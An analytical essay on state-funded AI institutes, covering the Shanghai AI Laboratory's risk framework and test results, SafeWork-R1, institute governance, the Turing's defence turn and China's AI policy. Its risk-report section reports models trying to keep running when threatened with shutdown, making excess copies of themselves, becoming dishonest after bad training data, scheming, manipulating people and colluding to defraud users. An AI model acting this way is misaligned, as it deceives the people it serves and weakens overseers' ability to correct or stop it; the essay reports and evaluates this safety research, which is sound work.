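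The dangerous part of the graph is the lower right, where a system is very capable and not very safe. Yang and colleagues put their "red lines" there, taking them from the scientists' dialogues that produced the Beijing proposals of 2024. The lines cover AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. An earlier "yellow line" serves as a warning. Models need only basic tests until they reach it, and stricter checks once they pass it.

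The angle has no fixed meaning until someone chooses units for the two axes. If a developer measured capability from 0 to 100 and safety from 0 to 10, perfectly balanced progress would rise at about 6 degrees. The laboratory's own graphs have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 risk report, plotted safety against a capability score that depends on which other models they tested. For each test, the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1:

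score = (model's result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

On GAIA, a test of AI assistants, results ranged from 4.9 to 61.2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 60.0, which gives it a score of 0.98. Adding a model with a result of 90 would have lowered Claude's score to 0.65, even though Claude had not changed. The meaning of a 45-degree line on such a graph would therefore change after every major release.

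Equal progress might also be too little. If a new model fails half as often but does ten times as much damage when it fails, the expected harm is five times higher. The law works better as a rule of thumb for dividing effort and a reminder that safety work should start before a model is finished.

### From a threat to a coloured zone

The laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. AI45Lab's *Publications*, a page from the laboratory's safety team, lists the framework's parts as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

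AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts severe risks into four groups by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between widely used AI and the institutions around it.

The testers then analyse each risk in three parts, which the framework abbreviates as E-T-C:

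- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, and what tools and access it has.
- **Threat source:** who or what would cause the harm.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

The three parts matter together because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that finds software flaws is useful to a company's security team, but a criminal group could run thousands of copies of it against hospitals.

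In the framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to one. Together they define three zones. A model in the green zone can be released routinely with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, release or both until the risk is lower.

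Defining a red line by its outcome keeps attention on the harm, but makes it hard to test whether a model has crossed the line. Testers can measure a model's skills in a laboratory, but they have to judge how likely those skills are to lead to the harm, because they can't wait for it to happen.

### Persuasion, step by step

Persuasion shows how the method works, because the testers could try it on people without putting anyone in danger.

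1. **Outcome.** The testers looked for models that cause significant shifts in opinion through conversation, especially by hidden or unfair means. The harm they feared was manipulation of public opinion on a large scale.
2. **Environment.** A model holds a conversation of several turns with a person, as it might in a political campaign or an advertisement.
3. **Threat source.** Someone instructs the model to manipulate people, or uses a persuasive model for political or commercial ends.
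4. **Capability.** The model needs general reasoning and language skills. It also needs empathy, a talent for flattery and a style that people cannot tell from a human's.
5. **Measurement.** The laboratory recruited 8,913 people, who discussed topics such as nuclear energy and disposable plastics with a model. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The model's task was to move them towards the opposite side.
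6. **Zone.** The testers judged from the results how much control the models need.

If someone starts at 3 and ends at 6, the shift is +3. Any positive shift counts as a success. If *S* is the share of successful conversations, the safety score is

safety = 1 − *S*

The published results cover nine models. Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded people most often, in 63.1% of conversations, so its safety score was 0.369. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest rate, 41.1%, and a safety score of 0.589. More capable models were generally more persuasive. Chen and colleagues placed most models in the yellow zone.

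That is a reasonable precaution, but the score does not separate manipulation from good argument. A model loses safety points for changing someone's mind about nuclear energy with accurate facts and gains them for arguing badly. On this measure, a model can become both more capable and safer only by declining to persuade people. The experiment also didn't include human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether these models are better at changing minds than a good canvasser.

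### Two rounds of testing

The July 2025 report gave test results for 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at the laboratory tested 13 newer models, adding models from Moonshot AI, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and xAI.

| Area | Zone in July 2025 | Main finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
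| Cyber offence | Green | Little success in harder, more realistic tests |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Models changed other models' opinions in 82–99% of conversations |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A small share of bad training data can make a model dishonest in unrelated areas |
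| Uncontrolled AI research | Green | Agents can drift from safe behaviour as they collect memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | The threat of shutdown made some models more likely to try to keep running |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | No update |

The seven areas cover three of the framework's four groups, leaving out accidents. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it thinks the danger lies in the whole social system, which a threshold for one model cannot capture. In its experiment on a simulated social network, fraudulent agents running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the ordinary users when they could cooperate and 17% when they could not.

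The summary of the first report is more reassuring than its chapter on self-replication, in which an AI agent sets up working copies of itself. According to the summary, most models were green and only certain reasoning models were yellow. The chapter concludes that AI agents "currently occupy a yellow zone". It lists Qwen2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, among the models below its warning threshold. It also reports that models which reasoned before acting tended to behave more cautiously.

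The headline result, that no model crossed a red line, needs a similar qualification. For self-replication, the red line is widespread disruption of critical digital systems. The testers wrote that they could not assess this with present methods and would need engineers and security experts to help judge it. The tests therefore could not have shown whether a model crossed the self-replication line.

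However, the chapter contains good evidence for one part of the AI-45° Law. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model never managed to copy itself, the medium one did so in 40% of attempts, and the largest succeeded every time. But the largest Qwen2.5 model always made too many copies, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was at least as capable, completed its task without making excess copies. More capability made dangerous behaviour possible, and the developer's choices probably affected whether it happened.

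The laboratory said it updated the report in 2026 because models had become better at reasoning and coding, more of them worked as independent agents, and open-weight models accounted for about a third of the use on one large platform. It also cited new kinds of failure that researchers had described, such as dishonesty that spreads from one area of training to others.

The second report does more than the first to test remedies. Having an AI attacker look for weaknesses in a computer system while an AI defender repaired them raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30%. Training on records of how people resist persuasion cut the average shift in opinion by 62% in a small Qwen model and 49% in a larger one. Cleaning the training data only partly reduced dishonesty. Telling self-improving agents to behave safely gave what the laboratory called superficial protection.

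The laboratory's 2025 and 2026 persuasion results are hard to compare. In 2025 it found that models are easier to persuade than people. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 94% of its conversations with another model and 63% of those with people. The high 2026 figures come from models persuading models, so they probably overstate the danger to the public.

The cyber results are also inconsistent. AI45Lab's plain-language summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, reports that every model failed against active defences, but its own table gives three models a third of the marks in that category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.335, so it was fair to describe the models' ability as limited in January 2026, when testing ended. That description is unlikely to hold for December's models. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that several models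 had crossed a key threshold on its separate risk monitor.

Most importantly, version 1.5 makes the zones less prominent. The 2025 report's overview table gives a zone for nearly every test. Version 1.5 has no zones in the equivalent table, and its conclusions call current risks "manageable" without assigning any. Readers can learn a lot from the new experiments, but they cannot easily tell which of the 13 models needs controlled release.

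### SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1 is the laboratory's attempt to build a model that keeps to the 45-degree line. Its design follows a "ladder" that Yang and colleagues borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes seeing a pattern, intervening to change something and imagining what would have happened otherwise. On the lowest rung, developers train a model on examples of good answers. On the middle rung, people can inspect and correct its reasoning. On the highest, the model evaluates its own choices and predicts what different ones would have led to.

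The technical report *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how the developers trained the model in stages by trial and error. Separate programs called verifiers scored its answers against several principles, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers wanted the model to consider safety while working out an answer, instead of relying on a filter afterwards. Users can also edit the finished system's written reasoning to correct a mistake before it affects the answer.

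The laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images. *SafeWork-R1* (Wang, 2025), a post about the project, reports that the new model did 46.54% better on safety tests and 13.45% better on average across seven tests of general ability. Since both improved, safety and capability do not always trade off.

SafeWork-R1's 13% gain over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is weaker evidence that safety and general ability help each other. SafeWork-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B does not. Training a model to reason usually improves its general scores, so the gain may have little to do with safety. A better comparison would be with a copy of the same Alibaba model that had the same amount of reasoning training without the safety verifiers. Safety training would have helped if SafeWork-R1 beat that copy on general tests, and would have done no harm to general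 ability if the two scored the same.

The gain also came from one round of training on a finished model. Under the law, safety should keep pace over many generations of increasingly capable models. The published scores don't show whether the model is above or below the line, because the 46% gain in safety and the 13% gain in ability come from different tests.

The *SafeWork-R1* model card lists a version built on the laboratory's own InternVL3-78B, so the laboratory has applied the method to part of its Intern family. Intern-S1-Pro, the trillion-parameter science model, belongs to a separate line.

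### Does the laboratory apply the rules to itself?

Neither risk report includes tests of an Intern model. Intern-S1-Pro came out too late for version 1.5, whose testing had ended four days earlier, on 31 January 2026. The laboratory had released Intern-S1 in 2025, so the end date does not explain why that model was left out. The laboratory may have tested both privately, but no public assessment places either in a zone.

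The laboratory tested stronger models than its own and found them below the red lines. This is fairly good evidence that its own models are also below the lines for persuasion, but weak evidence for biology. The Intern models are weaker overall than the best American ones but were trained heavily on science, and Intern-S1-Pro easily beat GPT-5.2 on a test of ordinary biology. A high score on that test does not make a model dangerous, but it shows that a general ranking is a poor guide to this model's knowledge.

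Biology and chemistry are also where the gap in testing matters most. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone in these areas. It then released a large open-weight science model, and eleven days later published a risk report that did not update its biology and chemistry assessments.

The framework requires controlled release for a yellow model, which is difficult if the weights are open. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and users can train away many safeguards. If an Intern model were rated yellow in biology, the laboratory would have to withhold the weights at first, remove dangerous knowledge before release, or explain why it considered its safeguards strong enough.

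A red result should stop a release, since the framework calls for "suspension of development and/or deployment", in Chen and colleagues' words. The "and/or" leaves room to stop selling a model while continuing to train it. The laboratory has not had to apply the rule in public, because none of the models it tested was rated red. It cannot suspend other developers' models, so the rule could bind only its own Intern models, and it is not known to have delayed any of those for safety reasons.

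Outside checking is limited. Concordia AI is outside the laboratory but worked as its partner. It co-wrote the framework, carried out the 2025 biological and chemical tests, and had three staff members among the 2025 report's contributors. None of the three is an author of version 1.5, which thanks Concordia for its collaboration. China's AI safety network could in principle do the checking, but the laboratory is one of the network's founding members, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

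Zhou's position raises the same difficulty, because he was scientific director of the 2025 risk report and also leads the laboratory that releases the Intern models. Any decision to hold back a model would put two of his aims in conflict. According to his university page for the report by Chen and colleagues, international AI safety institutions have adopted the framework, but the page doesn't name them.

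### Compared with companies' frameworks

By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The laboratory's framework resembles them in its main parts, such as thresholds, tests and safeguards that grow stricter with risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also finds that the companies' policies include plans for internal and external oversight and for regular updates.

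The Shanghai laboratory differs from companies mainly in whose models it tests. Companies mostly write their frameworks to govern their own releases, and they can test a model before anyone else has it. The Shanghai laboratory has published tests of other developers' models after release. These tests are useful to the public because they evaluate Chinese and American models in the same way, and because a company has little reason to publish bad news about its rivals in such detail. The laboratory also has less to lose by publishing them, since a bad result reflects on another developer.

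External reviews of companies' risk tests are also "far from independent", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index criticised xAI for setting numerical thresholds without specifying what happens when a model crosses one, whereas the laboratory's framework specifies a response for its zones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which has a co-author from Concordia AI, finds that frontier AI safety practice often departs from established risk management.

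AI Frontiers contrasted the laboratory, which had published a framework and results, with Chinese companies that had promised frameworks but not delivered them. Some of those companies have since begun to restrict their models. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot was limiting Kimi's help with cyberattacks. The laboratory could make a comparable move by publishing a risk zone for its next Intern model before releasing the weights.

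## Who controls the institutes

If Zhou Bowen wanted the Shanghai AI Laboratory to release an Intern model that belonged in the red zone, somebody else would need the power to stop him. Different people can hold different powers over an institute, and five questions help to separate them:

1. Who founded the institute?
2. Who appoints and removes its head?
3. Who pays, and on what terms?
4. Who can change its mission?
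5. Who inspects it?

### Funded, run and owned

An institute is state-funded if public money pays for most of its work. It is state-run if officials decide who it hires and what it studies, as they do at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. It is state-owned if the state holds legal title to it, as Saudi Arabia does with Humain. A state can own an institute and leave its managers alone, or impose its decisions on an institute it doesn't own by threatening to stop funding it.

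According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has members instead of shareholders, so it has no owner. Its members are the five universities that helped found it and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that gives it the most money.

| Body | Founder | Who picks the head | Who can change the mission | Who inspects it |
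|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Beijing city government, with the science ministry | Its board, under national guidelines | The board | Its funders |
| BIGAI | Song-Chun Zhu, with city and ministry backing | Its board, under national guidelines | The board | Its funders |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Not made public | Not made public | Not made public |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | Its parent council | The council | The council |
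| Alan Turing Institute | UK government and five universities | Its trustees | The trustees | EPSRC, the Charity Commission and private auditors |
| ARIA | UK Parliament | Ministers chose the first head and appoint the chair | Parliament | National Audit Office |
| RAISE | European Commission | The Commission | The Commission, with the member states | European Court of Auditors |

### Boards and Party organisations in China

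The World Robot Conference's exhibitor profile, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, describes BIGAI as a "new-type research and development institution". China uses this form for non-profit institutes that have state backing but looser rules on hiring and pay than older state institutes. Under the science ministry's 2019 guidelines, a board that includes the funders should choose the director, amend the charter and approve the budget. The director runs the institute day to day. The guidelines also call for a Communist Party organisation inside each institution to provide political leadership.

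At BAAI in Beijing, Huang Tiejun chairs the board and Wang Zhongyuan runs the academy. Both took over from others, so the academy has already survived a change of leadership. Zhu founded BIGAI, also in Beijing, and still heads it. Its research programme rests on his theory, CUV. The board could replace him, but a successor who didn't believe in CUV would have to restart most of the work.

The Shanghai laboratory's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had also founded the AI company SenseTime. Zhou took over after Tang died in December 2023. The city government founded the laboratory and is its main funder, so it could probably stop a release that worried it, though it is not known to have done so. Little is public about how boards and Party organisations divide decisions at any of the three institutes. A Party organisation is unlikely to have views on neural network design, but it would probably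 have a say if an institute wanted to publish something politically embarrassing.

### A council, a statute and a network

The Technology Innovation Institute comes closest to being state-run. It belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, which sets research strategy for the emirate. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates. The council could switch the institute's work from language models to drones without having to persuade any independent trustees.

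A 2022 act of Parliament set up ARIA so that ministers would not choose its projects, though they can give it directions on national security grounds. ARIA could therefore drop the £18 million machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI without asking a minister. Ministers do appoint its chair, and they can dissolve it by regulation once the act is ten years old. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* lists Max Jaderberg, a former DeepMind researcher, among the board's new non-executive directors. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so citizens have no legal right to request most of its documents.

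RAISE is a set of grants and networks that the Commission manages directly. Scientists who receive its grants continue to work for their own universities. The Commission can therefore redirect RAISE by changing the next call for proposals, but it has no research staff to reassign.

### What the institutes spend

The Turing publishes the fullest accounts. In the year to March 2025 it had an income of £49.0 million and spent £58.1 million, covering the gap from its reserves. Research councils supplied 46% of the income, and 29% came through a trading subsidiary that handles its defence and security partnership. Defence was therefore already its second-largest source of income before ministers asked for more defence work. Annual payments from EPSRC's £100 million core grant rise from £18 million in the first year to £22 million in 2028–29.

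ARIA's first budget was £800 million over several years, and the RAISE pilot has €107 million. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi council pledged $300 million to a foundation supporting the Falcon models, but the council is not known to publish a yearly budget for the institute. The three Chinese institutes are not known to publish yearly budgets either, although the 2019 guidelines call for new-type institutions to release annual reports.

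By comparison, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November article "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...". It spent about $17.6 billion that quarter, or roughly $190 million a day. The Turing spends less in a year than Anthropic spent in half a day. Much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, which the Turing does not do, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

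### The Turing's turn towards defence

The Alan Turing Institute was in trouble before ministers intervened. An independent panel reviewed it in 2023, and EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) published the findings with responses from EPSRC and the institute. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the panel saw clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back. EPSRC then attached conditions to its funding. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership.

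In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle wanted defence and national security at the core of the institute's work and suggested new leadership. He wrote that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" and that ministers might review the long-term funding in 2026. He also wanted the institute to depend less on government money from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The demands for a defence focus and for less reliance on government money conflict, because an institute with more income of its own can more easily refuse a minister.

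Kyle had no formal power to order any of this, because the Turing's trustees set its strategy and recruit its chief executive. Each founding member is entitled to one board seat, but there must be at least as many independent trustees as members' trustees, and the independent chair has the casting vote. However, the trustees needed the next grant, and the current one included a review halfway through.

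In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*, they alleged that spending decisions showed no evidence of trustee oversight and that the institute had a culture of "fear and defensiveness". On 15 August the institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that Gurr told staff that defence would not be the "sole focus" and that the institute had already set up a working group of officials and its own staff. The whistleblowers called the response "performative".

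The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that by then the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case and about 50 of more than 400 employees had heard that they might lose their jobs. The policy stayed in place after Kyle left the science department in a reshuffle the same month. His former department argued that because the institute relied heavily on public money, it was fair for government to have "some kind of input on its future", according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

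The trustees asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could serve defence and intelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a government minister told the House of Lords that November that Kyle had been "proposing a set of changes", and that defence was one of three priorities alongside health and the environment. UKRI's panel went further in spring 2026, calling for a single mission centred on security. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that Gurr had just left to chair the competition regulator, a post that ministers fill. George Williamson took over as chief executive in May and adopted the panel's mission.

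The Alan Turing Institute's project cuts came before Kyle's letter, though some accounts blame him for them. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credits the letter with a transformation that removed 78 projects from the institute's portfolio. The institute's report dates those decisions to the year ending in March 2025, and its chief scientist said in April that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. UnHerd (2025) instead presented the protests as the work of staff who were angry about losing their projects. That may explain some of the anger, but it doesn't explain the 2023 panel's criticisms or the letter that 93 staff signed in 2024.

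Kyle's letter changed the priority order of the remaining subjects. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, accepted that the Turing should do some defence work, but said that making defence almost its only subject was a "perversion" of its original mission. The government was entitled to attach conditions to future grants, but openly changing the charter would have been more honest than continuing to describe the institute as independent while using its funding to direct it.

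The institute's independence also made the complaint harder to deal with. UKRI, its main funder, received the anonymous complaint and passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team, explaining that it could not investigate a separate legal entity. So the state had enough influence to change the institute's priorities, but UKRI did not think it had the authority to investigate how managers treated staff.

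### The Beijing Academy on the Entity List

A foreign government can also limit what an institute does. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 80 organisations, including BAAI, to its Entity List, which restricts American suppliers' sales to them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025).

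The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) requires suppliers to get a licence before providing BAAI with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default. The rule also covers some products made abroad, such as a chip from a Taiwanese factory that relies on American technology. It does not freeze BAAI's money or forbid Americans to meet its staff. Published research and open-source software mostly fall outside the export rules, so Americans can still download BAAI's models.

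Officials from the US Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide which organisations are on the Entity List. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add one, they need only reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will be. They don't have to warn it beforehand.

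The stated reason was that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The bureau gave one explanation for both organisations and published no contracts or projects, so readers can't tell what it thinks BAAI itself did.

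BAAI called its addition to the US export control list a "mistake" and asked Washington to revoke the decision (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). It described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution". According to ABC News, it called itself a "private" institution and said the decision had no factual basis (*US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). BAAI also said that its research was public and that it had taken part in international talks on AI safety (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

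Calling BAAI "non-governmental" may be legally accurate, because the 2019 guidelines let new-type institutions register as private non-profit bodies even when a government funds them. But the term is misleading about BAAI's funding, since Beijing's city government is its main funder. Being non-governmental also wouldn't be a reason to leave BAAI off the list, which includes many private companies. Openness is a better argument but not a conclusive one, because an army can download an open model, and an institute that publishes most of its work could still do some for the military. BAAI's complaint about missing evidence is fair, because the published rule contains almost none.

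The listing has not isolated the academy. By its own count, its models had been downloaded nearly 600 million times by March 2025 and more than a billion times by June 2026. The American computer scientists and Turing Award winners Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto gave keynotes at its conference that month, according to Barchart. Its RoboBrain team still had 512 Nvidia chips to train on, although the academy may have obtained them before the listing.

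The Wire China warned that blacklisting BAAI would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. That is plausible, because university lawyers may advise against joint projects even when the rules allow them. BAAI helped host the 2024 meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI, so losing it as a partner would be a setback.

### Are public institutes safer?

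Many supporters of public AI laboratories think that public control makes them safer than companies. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Shareholders push companies to release powerful AI before it is safe.
2. Public institutes have no shareholders, so nobody pushes them in this way.
3. Public institutes answer to the public.
4. The public wants AI to be safe.
5. So public institutes will be more careful than companies.

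Shareholders want revenue, and a company that holds back a finished model loses some. But they can also lose a great deal if a model causes a disaster, so their interests don't always favour haste. However, the harm from a disaster that killed many people would far exceed the company's value, and shareholders would bear only a small part of it. This supports the claim that companies take too much risk.

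State-funded institutes have no shareholders, but they face other pressures. BIGAI promises to serve "national strategies", and a government that sees AI as a race may want a model sooner than any investor would. Start-ups can also bring in commercial interests. BAAI, for example, incubated the robot maker Galbot and shares credit for Physis with a private company. A director who needs another grant in two years has much the same reason to announce impressive results as a founder who needs another round of investment.

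In theory, public institutes answer to the public because voters choose a government, which instructs a funder, which sets terms for a board, which appoints the head. The first step is missing in Abu Dhabi and Beijing, where residents cannot vote the government out. Britain has every step, yet ARIA is exempt from freedom of information requests, and the Turing's staff had to take their complaint to a charity regulator.

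Companies can be more open about money. American law requires a company that sells shares to disclose its quarterly costs, so outsiders know more about three months of Anthropic's spending than about any year of spending at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These disclosures protect investors, though, and don't show whether the company's models are dangerous.

The public may well want safe AI, but it also wants jobs, hospitals and defence, and ministers decide which of these an institute should work on. When the British government used its influence over the Turing, it asked for defence work. Williamson, whom the trustees then appointed, has said that he has seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity (reported by Stan). He may be right about the probabilities, but his appointment shows that public control does not guarantee a leader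 who worries about extreme risks.

The institutes' records don't support the conclusion either. Public money pays for both the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk framework and tests, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which promised a framework and is not known to have produced one. Britain's public bodies do a lot of safety work where that is their assigned task, as it is at the AI Security Institute and was in ARIA's original programme, so their mission explains this work better than their ownership does.

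A government can make safety a condition of funding an institute without owning it. UKRI now expects the Turing to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC. A city government could use the same kind of agreement to require its laboratory to publish tests for biological and cyber risks before releasing a model's weights. No funder is known to have set such a condition for any of the institutes that release general-purpose models.

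## What influence the institutes have on national policy

An institute has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. This is a demanding definition, because institutes often tell governments what those governments already think. A director who depends on public money has good reason to praise a strategy that ministers have just adopted, and a laboratory can put an existing decision into technical language without changing it. In both cases the institute's papers will closely match the official documents, as they would if the institute had persuaded the government.

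Nobody can rerun history without the institute, so the evidence has to be indirect. Three tests help:

- Order of dates: did the institute make its proposal before the government showed that it wanted the same thing?
- Shared wording: did an unusual term or requirement appear in the institute's work first and in the official text later?
- Official credit: did the government name the institute as a source or drafter of the policy?

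Timing, shared wording and official acknowledgments can all mislead. An institute and a ministry may respond to the same event a month apart, or pick up the same phrase from someone else. Governments thank people out of politeness and leave out people who mattered. Still, a policy that passes all three tests is fairly good evidence of influence, especially if the government had previously resisted the idea.

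*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) breaks finished regulations into their terms and requirements, then looks for the earliest appearance of each one in official papers, public debate and the news. A 2022 Chinese rule covers AI-generated media under the name "deep synthesis", a term few people used even in China. Technology companies had nudged regulators towards it because "deepfakes" sounded more ominous. The rule on recommendation algorithms protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by software. Sheehan traces that clause to a 2020 magazine article about food couriers, which drew on the work of Chinese labour sociologists and caused a public outcry.

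Outsiders can therefore change Chinese rules. Sheehan also found that Xi Jinping and other top leaders set the general direction but rarely shape the details, which leaves room for experts who work with mid-level officials.

### The "two bombs" proposal

Song-Chun Zhu, the director of BIGAI, is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body of about 2,000 members. At its yearly session, which opened in Beijing on 4 March 2023, he proposed that China give general AI the status it once gave "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. The conference can only make recommendations.

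These are the dates that matter for his case and for the other Chinese ones:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council's AI plan lists general AI models and theory among its research subjects |
| Late 2020 | BIGAI opens with the city's backing |
| March 2023 | Zhu makes his proposal |
| May 2023 | Beijing's city government publishes its measures on general AI |
| February 2025 | The China AI Safety and Development Association starts work |
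| August 2025 | The State Council issues its "AI+" opinions |
| September 2025 | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes version 2.0 of its AI safety framework |
| March 2026 | Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory becomes chair of TC260's AI safety group |
| July 2026 | Xi mentions loss of control over AI |
| September 2026 | TC260 publishes version 3.0 |

Beijing's measures came out eighty days after Zhu's proposal, and their calls for a unified theory and for "new paths" to general AI closely match his institute's work. The city has publicly credited the institute's research but has not credited Zhu with the policy. Tong Tong, BIGAI's simulated child, was one of the ten major achievements at a 2024 technology forum, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024). The city's official work report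 that year also mentioned her, according to a World Robot Conference profile of the institute.

Earlier events also make the timing weaker evidence of Zhu's influence. The city had helped found BIGAI in 2020 to build general agents, so it did not need Zhu to persuade it in 2023 that general AI mattered. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and much of the Beijing document deals with what a Chinese competitor would need, such as pooled computing power and open training data, an approach Zhu thinks is wrong. BIGAI probably did shape the part about alternative routes, because few other groups in the city were working on a unified theory or a programming language for agents. That would be influence on a city government, and it could have come through ordinary conversations with officials rather than the March proposal.

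Other regions began using the label in the same year. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition with more than 300 teams, and Inner Mongolia held one that drew over 120 companies. Local leaders have an incentive to do so because, according to Graylin and colleagues, their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A general AI programme could help with at least two of these.

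Zhu has had less success at the national level. The State Council's AI+ opinions, which appeared 29 months after his proposal, mainly cover the use of AI in science, industry, public services and government, and set up nothing like the bomb programme. Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025) summarises a January 2025 interview in which Zhu still argued that China should not copy the American focus on large language models and should try several routes at once. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific large models.

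The clearest trace of his view in national policy is a half-sentence in the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan about exploring development paths for general AI. It resembles the wording of a 2023 Beijing city document, and the word "paths" leaves room for alternatives to language models. The planners may have borrowed the phrase from the city, or they may have wanted noncommittal wording.

### Does China's leadership want general AI?

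Whether Zhu was repeating the leadership's wishes or failing to change them depends on what the leadership wanted. The Jamestown Foundation argues that general AI has become central to Chinese policy. Its case goes roughly as follows:

1. The 2017 plan made general AI a research goal.
2. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic source of national power and urged scientists to seek breakthroughs at its frontier. This endorsed the goal.
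3. From 2020, local governments founded institutes and wrote programmes for general AI, trying out policies that the centre could later adopt.
4. In 2025 the industry ministry and the State Council tied general models to the country's modernisation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
5. Frontier research and everyday use support each other. Use brings income and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology.
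6. So the leadership is pursuing general AI even where its documents talk about applications.

The first premise relies on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI. The second is an inference, since the foundation accepts that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The third is well documented, but it shows only what local governments in Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui wanted.

The milestones in the fourth premise are mostly about adoption. The AI+ opinions aim for smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without general AI. The passages the foundation quotes from the opinions do not contain the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence"), and the foundation calls some of the content "AGI-adjacent".

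The fifth premise is reasonable economics, but it makes the argument hard to disprove. If spending on factory software and spending on BIGAI both count as evidence that China is pursuing general AI, it is hard to imagine a budget that would count against the claim.

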